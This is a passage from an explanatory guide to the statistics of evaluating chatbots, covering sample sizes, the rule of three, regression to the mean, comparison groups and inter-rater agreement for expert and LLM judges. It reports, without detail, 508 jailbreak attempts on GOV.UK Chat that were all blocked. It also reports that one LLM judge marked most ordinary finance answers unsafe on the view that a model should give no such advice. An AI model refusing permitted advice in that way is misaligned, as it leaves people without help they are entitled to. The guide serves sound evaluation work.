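If 40 people give five ratings each, the 200 ratings can carry less information than 200 ratings from different people. How much less depends on the correlation between ratings by the same person. If the correlation is 0, one person's ratings are no more alike than ratings from different people, and the 200 ratings are equivalent to 200 independent ones. They are equivalent to only 40 if the correlation is 1, because each person always gives the same rating. For correlations in between, statisticians divide the number of ratings by the "design effect", 1 + (m −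 1) × r, where m is the number of ratings per person and r is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 200 ratings are equivalent to 200 ÷ 2.2, or about 91, independent ones.

So the charity has the equivalent of 91 independent ratings. If 90% of them are favourable, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. Treating every rating as independent would give 4. The difference is modest here, but it grows when a few people give many of the ratings, since one enthusiast who rates 100 answers can shift the average a long way. The Malaysian HIV chatbot's 200 ratings had this problem to some degree, because some came from the same men.

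Expert scores cluster in the same way. The 1,084 answers that GDS scored in the web pilot came from 419 conversations, and answers in one conversation tend to be about one subject and draw on the same pages. If their correlation were also 0.3, and each conversation had the same number of answers, the 1,084 would be worth about 730 independent answers. An easy remedy is to count people or conversations as well as ratings, and publish both numbers.

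### What five users are good for

Small tests are still excellent for finding out that a fault exists. A single user who gets stuck proves that users can get stuck, whatever the margin of error. GDS learned from the web pilot that people sometimes phrased questions in ways the chatbot couldn't answer, and responded by having the chatbot ask clarifying questions.

If a fault affects a share p of users, the chance that one user does not encounter it is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n users encounters it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them encounters it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

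| Share of users affected | Chance of seeing it with 5 users | With 12 users | With 99 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 63% |

The top row is the source of a famous rule in software design, that five test users are enough. Jakob Nielsen, a usability consultant, popularised it in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (2000). In his earlier research with Thomas Landauer, a single test user revealed 31% of an interface's problems on average, so five would reveal about 84%. Nielsen argued that a team with the budget for 15 users should test them in three groups of five and fix the problems found after each test, because the second group can then find problems that the first ones were hiding.

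Jared Spool and Will Schroeder replied in a 2001 paper that five users were "nowhere near enough". When they tested shopping websites, where people looked for different things in different ways, the first five users found only 35% of the problems. Laura Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested one system with 60 people and drew many random groups of five from them. The groups found about 85% of the problems on average, as Nielsen would have predicted, but one found 99% and another only 55%. When she drew groups of 20, the worst group found 95%.

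So Nielsen's average can be correct even if a particular team finds fewer faults. The average also doesn't show how widely faults vary in the share of users they affect. Suppose a chatbot has ten faults, of which five affect half of users and five affect 12%. The mean is still 31%, but five users would find, on average, about 72% of the faults, compared with 84% if every fault affected 31% of users. Most of the faults they missed would be the less common ones.

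Nielsen's advice for a small budget is right when the faults are in the part of a product that everybody uses. For a chatbot, that covers the chat window, the warnings and the length of the replies. Five tenants would very probably show the charity that people stop reading after the first sentence. The wrong notice period is closer to Spool and Schroeder's case, because a user meets it only if she asks about notice, and the observer has to know the law to notice the error. The five-user rule was not meant for finding dangerous answers, so a developer who uses it to declare a chatbot safe is misapplying it.

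### No harm in thirty uses

Suppose the charity runs a pilot with 30 tenants, follows up carefully with each one, and finds that the chatbot harmed none of them. How high could the rate of harm still be?

If the chatbot harms a share p of users, the chance that 30 independent uses all pass without harm is (1 − p)³⁰. At a harm rate of 1%, that chance is 74%, so a pilot of this size would probably find no harm. At 5% it is 21%, and at 10% it is 4%, which is unlikely but possible. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is usually set at the harm rate where the chance of finding no harm falls to 5%.

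The limit p for any number of uses n is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 30 uses, the rule gives 10%, while the exact limit is 9.5%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from their new keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a complication might be very good, or might have been lucky despite a true complication rate of nearly one in ten.

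Users made 508 attempts to "jailbreak" GOV.UK Chat during the two later pilots, that is, to trick it into an inappropriate or harmful reply. GDS reports that its safeguards stopped every one. By the rule of three, the success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one attempt in 170. Even that limit holds only if the attempts were independent and GDS noticed all of them. A few persistent people may have made many of the attempts, and a really successful one might be the hardest to notice. According to DSIT, the chatbot's security testers pointed out that nobody can guarantee that all attempts will fail.

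Some statisticians object to the rule of three. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that people nearly always know something about a risk before they collect any data, and should include that knowledge in the calculation. They also warn that an upper limit chosen out of caution can lead to bad decisions. For example, if the charity treated its upper limit of 10% as the chatbot's actual rate of harm, it might shut the chatbot down and send tenants back to a search engine that harms more of them.

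They are right that 10% is an upper limit and not an estimate. But prior knowledge needs a source, and with a small pilot the result depends mostly on that knowledge. Suppose the charity's lawyers tested the chatbot thoroughly enough before the pilot for the charity to be 95% sure that the rate of harm is below 3%. After 30 uses without harm, a standard calculation (starting from a beta distribution with a mean of 1%) lowers that 3% to about 2.3%. The charity's confidence may well be justified, but nearly all of it comes from the lawyers' tests. Without those tests, 30 uses without harm would leave the charity with an upper limit close to the 10% given by the rule of three.

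### When most harms go unreported

The charity followed up all 30 tenants. Most developers don't follow up anyone, and when they say there was no harm, they mean that nobody reported any. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that if a study found no adverse effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long.

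Missing some harms has the same effect as having fewer users. If users report only one harm in ten, a chatbot that harms 10% of its users produces reports from 1%. When none of 300 users reports a harm, the upper limit on the rate of reports is 3/300, or 1%, so the upper limit on the rate of harm is about 10%. Checking 30 users and finding no harm would give the same limit. In general, the limit is 3 ÷ (n × s), where n is the number of users and s is the share of harms that users report.

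Nobody knows what share of harms chatbot users report. Medical researchers have studied the question for longer, because doctors and patients often don't report drug side effects to regulators. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* quotes a 2006 estimate that people report only 5% to 10% of side effects. Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a potentially fatal reaction in which the skin comes away. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 cases. Low reporting isn't inevitable, though, as the same paper cites an Australian hospital that had reported 72% of its severe skin reactions.

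| Share of harms that users report | Highest rate of harm compatible with silence from 300 users |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 72%, as at the Australian hospital | 1.4% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 4%, as in the Canadian study | 25% |

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators' official guidance tells companies not to calculate how common a side effect is from the reports people choose to send in. For an effect that never appeared in the trials, companies should instead apply the rule of three to the patients in those trials, whom researchers were monitoring.

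Chatbot users may well report less than doctors do, because a doctor who sees a rash knows that drugs can cause rashes, while a chatbot user may not suspect that an answer is wrong. When GDS interviewed people about GOV.UK Chat, some believed that its answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK, and others were sure that they would spot any mistake (*How we're designing GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). Both groups could miss mistakes, which would then go unreported. GDS now warns new users that the chatbot can be wrong while sounding confident, which might raise the share of errors that people report.

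If almost everyone would have reported a harm, the absence of reports is some evidence that the harm is rare. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city in which 99% of residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary. A burglary may still have happened, but burglary there is at least rare. If only 10% answer, the lack of reports is much weaker evidence. The charity can get closer to the 99% case by contacting a random group of tenants a month later and asking each of them what happened.

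### Looking for something that happens once in 1,300 conversations

Some harms are so rare that even careful checking of a few hundred users would probably miss them. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, 0.076% of Claude conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. By the formula for the five-user test, somebody would have to examine about 3,940 conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one such case (1 − (1 − 0.00076)³⁹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.95).

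If GOV.UK Chat had a problem at that rate, the 419 conversations that GDS reviewed and scored in the web pilot would have had a 27% chance of including at least one case, and the 29 that it analysed in detail would have had a 2% chance. These sample sizes were reasonable for judging accuracy, where failures are common enough to count. But most teams doing the same work would have found no cases of a problem this rare, and would have had no way of knowing that it existed.

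Reading 3,940 conversations is a lot of work, and the reader also has to recognise the case when it comes up. Reviewers can find more cases per hour by looking where trouble is likely. The charity could read every conversation that mentions court papers, for instance, and GDS uses automated monitoring to flag possible safety problems for people to review. However, a count of cases from conversations selected this way does not give the rate among all users.

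Finding one case also doesn't show how common such cases are. If the charity examined 3,940 random conversations and found exactly one, the 95% interval for the rate would run from less than 0.001% to about 0.14%. At 100,000 conversations a year, that range corresponds to anywhere from less than one tenant a year to about 140.

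## Studies without a comparison group

Suppose the charity solves all these sampling problems. It follows up all 200 tenants who had court papers and used the chatbot, and finds that 120 of them (60%) replied to the court on time. It still doesn't know how many of the 200 tenants the chatbot helped.

The chatbot's causal effect is the difference between how many of the 200 tenants replied on time with it and how many of the same tenants would have done so without it. With the chatbot, 120 replied on time. If 80 would have done so without it, the chatbot got 40 more people to reply on time. If 120 would have, it made no difference overall, and if 140 would have, it did harm.

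Nobody can observe how tenants who used a chatbot would have fared without it, but a comparison group of similar tenants who didn't use it provides an estimate. An uncontrolled study has no such group. It measures people after they use a chatbot, or before and after, and readers tend to assume that nothing would have changed without the chatbot.

### Why people change without a chatbot

People often seek help when their problems are at their worst, and many problems then ease with or without help. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of a Psychoeducational Intervention in Treatment-Naïve Patients* reports a trial of a teaching programme for people with depression. Patients who took the programme improved by 5.5 points on a depression questionnaire by its end and by 5.8 points at nine months. Patients who got only their usual care improved by 0.8 and 3.4 points at the same two times. Without the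 usual-care group, the whole 5.8-point improvement would have seemed to be due to the programme.

Practice can also raise scores. If the charity gives tenants the same quiz on housing law before and after a week of using the chatbot, some will do better the second time because they remember the questions. People may also use a chatbot eagerly for a fortnight because it is new and then forget about it, and a two-week study would miss that drop in use.

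Dropout can raise the average score even when nobody's score changes. Suppose 100 tenants rate their confidence in dealing with their landlord at an average of 5 out of 10. The 40 least confident, who average 3, then stop answering. The remaining 60 average 6.3, so confidence seems to have risen by 1.3 points.

Users may also improve because of other help they get during a study. Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, gave university students a chatbot built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use between four weekly sessions of group therapy. Among the 17 who finished, anxiety fell by an average of 3 points on a 21-point scale. The therapy alone might have caused the whole drop, and the study can't separate its effect from the chatbot's.

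### Regression to the mean

A less obvious problem arises when a study selects people for their high symptom scores. Anyone's score on a given day reflects both their usual state and temporary luck, such as a bad night's sleep, so the group will include many people who were having an unusually bad week. When they fill in the questionnaire again, most of that bad luck will have passed, and their average will fall towards the population's, an effect called regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts that Francis Galton first described it over a century ago, after finding that tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than they are.

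The size of the fall depends on how strongly people's first scores correlate with their later ones. If the population's average and spread stay the same, then:

Expected later score = population mean + retest correlation × (first score − population mean)

Suppose a population has a mean symptom score of 8 and a retest correlation of 0.6, and a developer recruits people whose scores average 14. Without treatment, their expected later average is 8 + 0.6 × (14 − 8) = 11.6, so a developer who gave them a useless chatbot would see an improvement of 2.4 points.

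People with worse first scores improve more. Someone who starts at 20 has an expected later score of 15.2, a fall of 4.8 points. *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption* (McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff, 2014) looked for this pattern in 967 people in New Zealand, because people in the control groups of alcohol trials often cut down their drinking, which some researchers had attributed to being asked about it. Over six months, those with higher first scores on a drinking questionnaire tended to show larger falls, as regression to the mean predicts.

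A study can have this problem even if it sets no minimum score, because people choose when to join. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* describes how patients tend to seek treatment, and so enter studies, when their symptoms peak. The charity's tenants probably also seek help when their housing problems are at their worst, since few people ask about eviction when their housing seems secure.

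### A pilot of a mental wellness chatbot

In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of a chatbot made by their employer. They recruited 125 American adults with at least mild anxiety or depression in three successive cohorts, so that the developers could improve the chatbot between cohorts. Participants used it for two weeks and earned $50 for each week in which they spent an hour on it.

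Average depression scores fell from 10.14 to 8.84, and anxiety scores from 10.38 to 9.18. Both analyses included only people who scored at least 5 on the relevant questionnaire at the start. This makes regression to the mean more likely, because it leaves out people with low first scores, whose scores would tend to rise.

Scores fell more among people who started with worse symptoms. Graupensperger and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot could do more for such people, though they urge caution because few participants had high scores. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. For anxiety, each extra point at the start went with about 0.27 points more improvement. By the formula above, a retest correlation of 0.73 would produce that slope even if the chatbot had no effect. If the population they recruited from also had an average score of about 5.5, regression to the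 mean would explain the whole average fall. Those two numbers are guesses. The chatbot may have helped, but the data are about equally consistent with it having no effect.

The researchers acknowledge most of this. They call the clinical results exploratory, name regression to the mean as a possible explanation, and warn that payment may have influenced what people reported. Some participants admitted using the app mainly for the money. But the researchers also write that limited use of the chatbot "produced detectable short-term clinical benefits", which a study without a comparison group can't establish.

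They also argue that the improvements, especially among people with worse symptoms, look larger than those of people on waiting lists in earlier research. One analysis they cite, *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* (Tong, Ho and colleagues, 2023), pooled the control groups of 107 trials of digital treatments. Using control groups from other studies is better than having none, but those people joined for different reasons and on different terms. A fair comparison for the people with the worst symptoms would be untreated people whose symptoms were equally severe at the start.

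The pilot was much better evidence about the product. The chatbot's usability score was good, at 75 out of 100, but only about 40% of participants agreed that its responses helped their mental health. Participants complained that it kept asking the same questions and began every reply with their name. People in the first cohort wanted guidance on how long a session should last, so the developers added timed sessions. Some people in the later cohorts then complained that the timer cut them off. A developer can act on all of these findings without knowing how participants would have fared without the chatbot.

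The pilot also tested a safety procedure. Software flagged messages from ten participants. A clinician reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none needed a phone call. This shows that clinicians could keep up with the alerts from a group of 125 people. It provides little evidence about users in danger, because the researchers had excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts.

### A pilot of a chatbot for giving up smoking

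Abroms, Wysota and colleagues built BeFreeBot on GPT-4o and offered it to 23 smokers for four weeks (*ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, 2025). At the end, 7 of the 23 (30%) said they had not smoked for seven days. The researchers counted the four people who didn't answer the final survey as smokers. Leaving them out would have raised the figure to 37%.

Even if the 30% were certain, it would be hard to say what caused it. All the participants had to set a date for quitting within a week. They also received one or two automated texts a day from a separate programme, modelled on others that had roughly doubled people's chances of quitting. The chatbot recommended nicotine replacement and other medicines to most of its users, and seven participants never texted it. To isolate the chatbot's effect, the researchers would have had to give everyone the texts but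 only half of them the chatbot. Abroms and colleagues cite a similar 2019 experiment by Perski and others, which found that adding an older, scripted chatbot to a smoking app improved results.

The pilot did show that people would use the chatbot. Sixteen of the 23 participants texted it, even though the daily messages came from a different number. Letting people reply to the same number was among their most common suggestions. The chatbot was instructed to introduce itself but did so in only 7 of 16 conversations, and 10 of its 328 replies were error messages or blanks.

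The researchers checked the transcripts and reported that none of the 328 replies contradicted American guidelines on quitting smoking. This is encouraging, but some of the evaluators had also helped to develop the chatbot, which Abroms and colleagues say could have biased the results. Two people coded each conversation independently, which protects against one person's carelessness but not against a shared hope that the chatbot will do well. Developers can avoid this problem by paying outsiders to assess the replies.

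Neither team was wrong to run a pilot without a comparison group. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for reviewing how researchers choose comparisons for such trials. The reviewers will treat "no control" as a separate category and judge each study by whether its aim requires a comparison. A study needs one to find out whether a chatbot makes people better, but not to find out whether they can use it.

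### Few studies can test cause and effect

For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford searched a collection of 1,686 papers and found that 52 provided strong causal evidence. Schwartz reported the results in Education Week (*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, 2026).

That is about 3%. The other 97% include surveys, descriptions and reviews that were not designed to measure an effect. Of the 868 papers the researchers screened for the latest update, 201 were randomised trials or had similar designs, and 32 of those passed. A language model did the first round of screening and may have missed some good studies.

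Combining many weak studies doesn't solve the problem. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of meta-analyses on AI in education. All had reached favourable conclusions, but the audit found serious flaws in them.

Comparison groups often changed the conclusion. In one trial that Walker and colleagues summarise, 50 student teachers in Germany analysed physics data with either a specialised chatbot or Excel. The chatbot users enjoyed the work more and thought their method more effective, but they learned no more than the Excel group. Without that group, the trial would have shown only that students learned something with the chatbot and liked using it.

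### Compared with what?

"Does the chatbot help?" is an incomplete question, because the answer depends on what people would use instead.

| Comparison | Question for the tenants' charity | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Is the chatbot better than no help? | Whether any help at all would have done as well |
| A leaflet | Does a conversation add anything to the same information? | Whether tenants would do better with a search engine |
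| Web search | Is it better than what many tenants do now? | Whether a general chatbot would do as well |
| The plain hosted model | Do the charity's documents and instructions add anything? | Whether either chatbot is better than a leaflet |
| A human adviser | Can it handle these questions as well as staff do? | Whether it does as well on harder cases |

Bean and colleagues chose perhaps the most realistic comparison, which was whatever people would normally use at home.

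Developers have an incentive to choose a weak comparison. Druart and colleagues point out that a dull control, such as a page of basic information, can make an engaging chatbot look more effective than it is, because people respond to attention and to the expectation of getting better. A control can also be too strong if it accidentally includes the part of the treatment that works. For the wellness chatbot, a fair control might be writing in a journal for an hour a week, for the same pay. A trial in the Stanford review used a similar control with 134 university students, who either discussed their social problems with an AI companion every day for two weeks or wrote about them in a journal.

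The most important comparison for a specialised chatbot is with the plain hosted model, and it is perhaps the one most often missing. It tests whether the developer's work adds anything to a product that users could open on their phones. In another trial in the Stanford review, 241 German pupils studied with a GPT-4o chatbot, either in its standard form or with extra prompts meant to motivate them or improve their study strategies. Neither kind of prompt significantly improved what they learned. In the Turkish experiment, by contrast, GPT Tutor's more detailed system prompt prevented the fall in exam scores that GPT Base caused. Walker and colleagues suggest that what a developer adds may matter more than whether the tool is specialised.

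The obvious comparison for GOV.UK Chat is the search box on the same website. When a reader asked in 2024 whether the Government Digital Service had compared the two in its first pilot, the lead data scientist replied that it had not, because its existing measures of search weren't suitable. The pilot's favourable survey results therefore had no equivalent figure for search. According to DSIT's official record as of October 2025, later research found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing alone and "comparable to using GOV.UK Search", and users found it a better starting point for exploring a topic. This result is more modest than a satisfaction score suggests, but more useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for a chatbot.

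### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose 60% of tenants reach the right decision with a web search, and the charity hopes that its chatbot will raise this to 75%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of people it needs in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

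Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.75 and p̄ is their average, 0.675. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The top of the fraction is about 3.42 and the bottom is 0.0225, so the charity needs about 152 people per group, or 304 in all. If it expects a fifth of them to drop out, it should recruit 190 per group.

Detecting a smaller effect takes far more people. The charity would need about 644 people per group to detect a rise half as large, from 60% to 67.5%. If it had only 23 per group (the smoking pilot had 23 people in total), it would have about a one in five chance of detecting even the 15-point rise. A small trial that finds "no significant difference" may therefore have missed a worthwhile improvement.

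The charity should also allow for people who never open the chatbot. If a third of those offered it don't use it, a 15-point benefit for users becomes a 10-point difference between the groups, and the charity needs about 356 people in each. It should keep the non-users in the analysis and compare everyone it offered the chatbot with everyone it didn't, because people who use a chatbot may be more likely to answer court papers anyway.

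### Cheaper designs

A crossover study needs fewer people because each person tries both options. The charity could give every volunteer two invented cases, one to solve with the chatbot and one with a search engine, and choose at random which tool comes first and which case goes with each tool. Differences in ability between volunteers largely cancel out. According to *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, regression to the mean should also affect both conditions about equally. The design works badly when the first option has a lasting effect. Medical researchers leave a gap between treatments so that the first can wear off, but a tenant who has learned the notice period from the chatbot will still know it when she tries the search engine. The two cases must therefore depend on different rules.

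Staggered release suits a charity that already planned to launch gradually. If it has ten local offices, it can introduce the chatbot at one office a month, in random order, and compare the offices that have it with those still waiting. Comparing offices within the same month avoids mistaking the effects of a new housing law or a winter ban on evictions for effects of the chatbot. The charity would need more tenants than in an ordinary trial, because tenants at the same office tend to resemble each other, much like several ratings from one person.

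Randomised access is often the simplest design. When more people want a chatbot than the developer can admit, the developer can choose users by lottery and follow up both those who get in and those who don't. A lottery could have turned the waiting list for GOV.UK Chat's web pilot into a comparison group at little extra cost. The charity would have to let tenants without the chatbot keep ringing the helpline, so its trial would test what the chatbot adds to the existing service.

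### Do models change too fast for trials?

Many developers reasonably object that a trial takes so long that its results apply to a model nobody uses any more. GOV.UK Chat changed models between its three pilots, each time to a newer one or one from a different company, and the models in Bean's trial were out of date before the results appeared. If the charity spent a year measuring evictions, it would probably have replaced its chatbot by the time it had results.

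Uncontrolled studies go out of date as quickly as trials do, so rapid model changes are a weaker argument for them than they seem. A satisfaction score from 2024 is no better a guide to today's model than a trial from 2024, and without a comparison group it couldn't show what the old model achieved.

Many trials are also short. One in the Stanford review gave 58 American high school students either an interactive AI tool or a digital textbook and tested them again within a week. The charity could probably put 304 volunteers through an hour of invented cases in a few weeks. Researchers can also produce this evidence at a reasonable pace. The 32 studies Walker and colleagues added all appeared within nine months, and the team published its update early because AI was changing so fast.

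When an outcome takes months to appear, the charity can randomise access to the service and keep improving the chatbot during the trial. The result is the average effect of offering the chatbot, including any updates made along the way. It won't show which version helped most unless the trial is large enough to compare periods, but the decision to fund the service doesn't depend on that.

Some findings may also still apply after the model is replaced. Bean's participants left out important symptoms, and the Turkish students asked for answers they could copy. People will probably keep doing both, though a better model might respond differently. The developer of a new version therefore knows what to test first, and can repeat only that part of the trial with the new model.

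## Choosing measures that match the claim

A comparison group helps to show cause and effect, but some of the charity's claims will need other kinds of evidence. Validity is how well a measure supports a particular claim, so the same measure can be valid for one claim and useless for another. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) follows the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that researchers validate the inference they draw from a score, not the test itself. For example, a System Usability Scale (SUS) score of 80 is good evidence that tenants find a chatbot easy to use, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot gives the right notice period.

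Accurate data can still be used to support a false claim. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) traces many failures to data collected for one purpose and used as evidence for another. For example, the charity might count the messages its abuse filter blocks and later cite the low number as proof that its advice is safe. A measure can also fail because the concept behind it is vague. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) follows the political scientists Adcock and Collier in defining a concept precisely before writing instructions for scoring it. Before writing a questionnaire, the charity would have to decide whether "helpful" means that a tenant felt better or that she knew her deadline.

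| Claim | Measure that fits | What user feedback adds |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is easy to use | Watching people do set tasks, plus a usability scale | Most of the evidence, since users are the authority on what confused them |
| Its answers are correct | Experts score answers without knowing who or what wrote them | Suspect answers to check, and sometimes facts the experts had missed |
| It helps people decide | Task success, compared with an alternative such as web search | Reasons why people ignored or misread a good answer |
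| It improves lives | Outcomes in a controlled trial | Which outcomes matter to users, and effects nobody planned to measure |
| It is acceptably safe | Attempts to provoke dangerous answers before release, reviews of the log, and incident reports | Reports of harm, which deserve urgent attention, though silence counts for little |

Developers also make claims without writing them down. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that they set out their evidence for every claim with serious consequences, including claims that an interface only implies. For example, a chat window headed "Know your rights" implies that the answers are correct, even if a disclaimer says they may not be.

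### How expert review works

Only the first row of the table relies mainly on users' opinions. The second and fifth rows require experts to read answers, and how they read them matters a great deal.

The charity should draw a random sample from its log before anyone looks at the answers. Reviewers also need the earlier turns of each conversation, because a reply that looks fine alone may ignore something the tenant said two messages before. Someone should remove names and addresses, and hide the user's rating so that a thumbs-up doesn't influence the lawyer.

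Then it needs written criteria. The Government Digital Service uses six for GOV.UK Chat:

- whether an answer sticks to the retrieved guidance
- whether it addresses the question
- whether its facts are accurate
- whether it is complete
- whether performance is consistent
- "reputational safety", which covers inappropriate or inaccurate content

Keeping the first and third criteria separate is wise because a reply based on the charity's out-of-date leaflet would match its source and still be wrong. But a charity whose users could lose their homes also needs a criterion about harm, such as "a tenant who followed this answer could lose her home, money or a legal right".

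Without such a definition, judges can take "safe" to mean very different things. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models whether answers on subjects such as finance were safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other models rated most of them safe. Human experts could easily disagree in the same way.

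Two reviewers should then score each answer without seeing each other's marks. A Mayo Clinic team did this for a chatbot that answers patients' questions before and after surgery (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*). Two doctors from a pool of three independently classified each of 1,285 exchanges. They discussed their disagreements and brought in the third doctor when necessary. They judged 72.2% of the chatbot's responses correct.

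The charity would benefit from trying its criteria on about 30 answers first. If the lawyers disagree often, the wording probably needs work, and they should test the new wording on fresh answers. The charity should also keep the original marks after settling a dispute, since they show how hard the judgement was. If one lawyer thinks an answer is dangerous and the other doesn't, somebody should ring the tenant without waiting for them to agree.

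Experts can also rate answers badly. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) had to discard one doctor's marks on a set of 90 clinical answers. The doctor had called 88% of them unsafe, after calling only 6% unsafe in another set, and had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of the 90. The problem might have gone unnoticed if this doctor had been the only reviewer.

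### Why 96% agreement can mean nothing

Suppose two lawyers each review the same 100 answers, and each marks two as dangerous.

| | Second lawyer: safe | Second lawyer: dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **First lawyer: safe** | 96 | 2 |
| **First lawyer: dangerous** | 2 | 0 |

The two raters agree on 96% of the answers, but they never agree that an answer is dangerous. Their agreement is high mainly because most answers are safe. Two people who each marked two answers as dangerous at random would agree about as often.

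Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The lawyers would agree on 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 96.08% of answers by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.9608) ÷ 0.0392, or about −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

The same thing happens with real data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues rewrote answers in different styles without changing their meaning, and checked whether each model still gave the same verdict on safety. GPT-4o mini's verdicts agreed 98.9% of the time, but its score on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa was only 0.13. By the same measure, different models agreed far more on replies to violent and criminal requests (0.60 in English) than on regulated advice (−0.04).

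Many statisticians consider it a defect of kappa that it can be low when agreement is high. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, when one verdict accounts for more than about 60% of cases. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, and its value for the two lawyers is 0.96. The German rheumatology team chose Gwet's coefficients for this reason and got values above 0.9 for safety.

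The critics are right that kappa is unstable when one verdict is rare. If the lawyers had agreed on just one dangerous answer, kappa would have risen from −0.02 to 0.49, and AC1 only from 0.96 to 0.98. But AC1 was 0.96 even though the lawyers never agreed that an answer was dangerous, so it is not much use to someone worried about dangerous answers. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "substantial", don't apply to AC1, though Wilhelmi and colleagues used that scale for their Gwet coefficients.

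The best solution is to publish all four numbers in the table. Readers can then see that the lawyers called four answers dangerous between them but did not agree on any of the four. The table also makes clear that four answers are too few to show whether the lawyers can recognise danger, and that testing this requires a sample with more dangerous answers.

### Testing an LLM judge

An LLM judge can score every answer in the log for a few dollars, so developers want to use one in place of the lawyers. Its scores are another measure, and they can be more valid for some qualities than for others.

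In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to eye patients' questions, a judge agreed well with a senior ophthalmologist about accuracy (kappa 0.79) but only moderately about completeness (0.44). In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), judges rating health assistants came within one point of clinicians' scores 93% of the time for conversational quality but 79% for clinical safety, the lowest of six qualities. Collaco and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams and others in which the best judge matched human evaluators on only 4 of 11 criteria. If the charity reported one overall agreement figure, high agreement about tone could hide poor agreement about safety.

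A correction for judges' errors in one study can't be reused in another, because the judges in *PatientAgentBench* were stricter than clinicians about safety, while those in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) were more lenient. The second paper also warns against treating agreement among a panel of judges as proof, because four models can agree and still be wrong.

The Mayo Clinic study is a good model for the basic test. The team refined the judge's instructions on 132 questions that doctors had made up, then left the instructions unchanged while comparing the judge with the doctors on the 1,285 real exchanges. The judge flagged 322 of the 357 responses that doctors had marked incorrect (90%) and wrongly rejected 50 of the 928 correct ones.

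Those figures don't show that the judge would catch 90% of dangerous answers. "Incorrect" covered everything from missed emergencies to incomplete replies or chatting when the chatbot should have declined. The judge used the same model as the chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the two might miss the same errors. The 1,285 exchanges came from only 112 patients, so the results are less certain than the published margins suggest.

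A developer needs many dangerous answers to measure how well a judge detects danger. Afrasyab's first two samples contained too few, so he built a third of 72 answers. He chose questions that lacked important information, and included answers from models he had told to commit to a definite diagnosis or treatment. He ignored the judge's own verdicts when choosing, because a sample of answers the judge had flagged would have hidden the dangerous ones it missed.

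Doctors could assess 66 of the 72 answers and found six unsafe. The judge, GPT-5.4 nano, flagged all six, but also nearly half of the safe ones. Even this enriched sample was small, so flagging all six is compatible with a judge that misses more than a third of unsafe answers.

In the same study, the measured effect depended heavily on which model judged the answers. Afrasyab tested instructions meant to stop models giving overconfident answers. The instructions cut the rate of unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4 nano was the judge, but by 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers. The rate fell with both judges, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

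If the charity tests its judge on 50 dangerous replies that its lawyers wrote, it should also test it on real answers to risky questions, since invented mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. If the judge caught 45 of the 50, its true detection rate would probably be between 79% and 96%.

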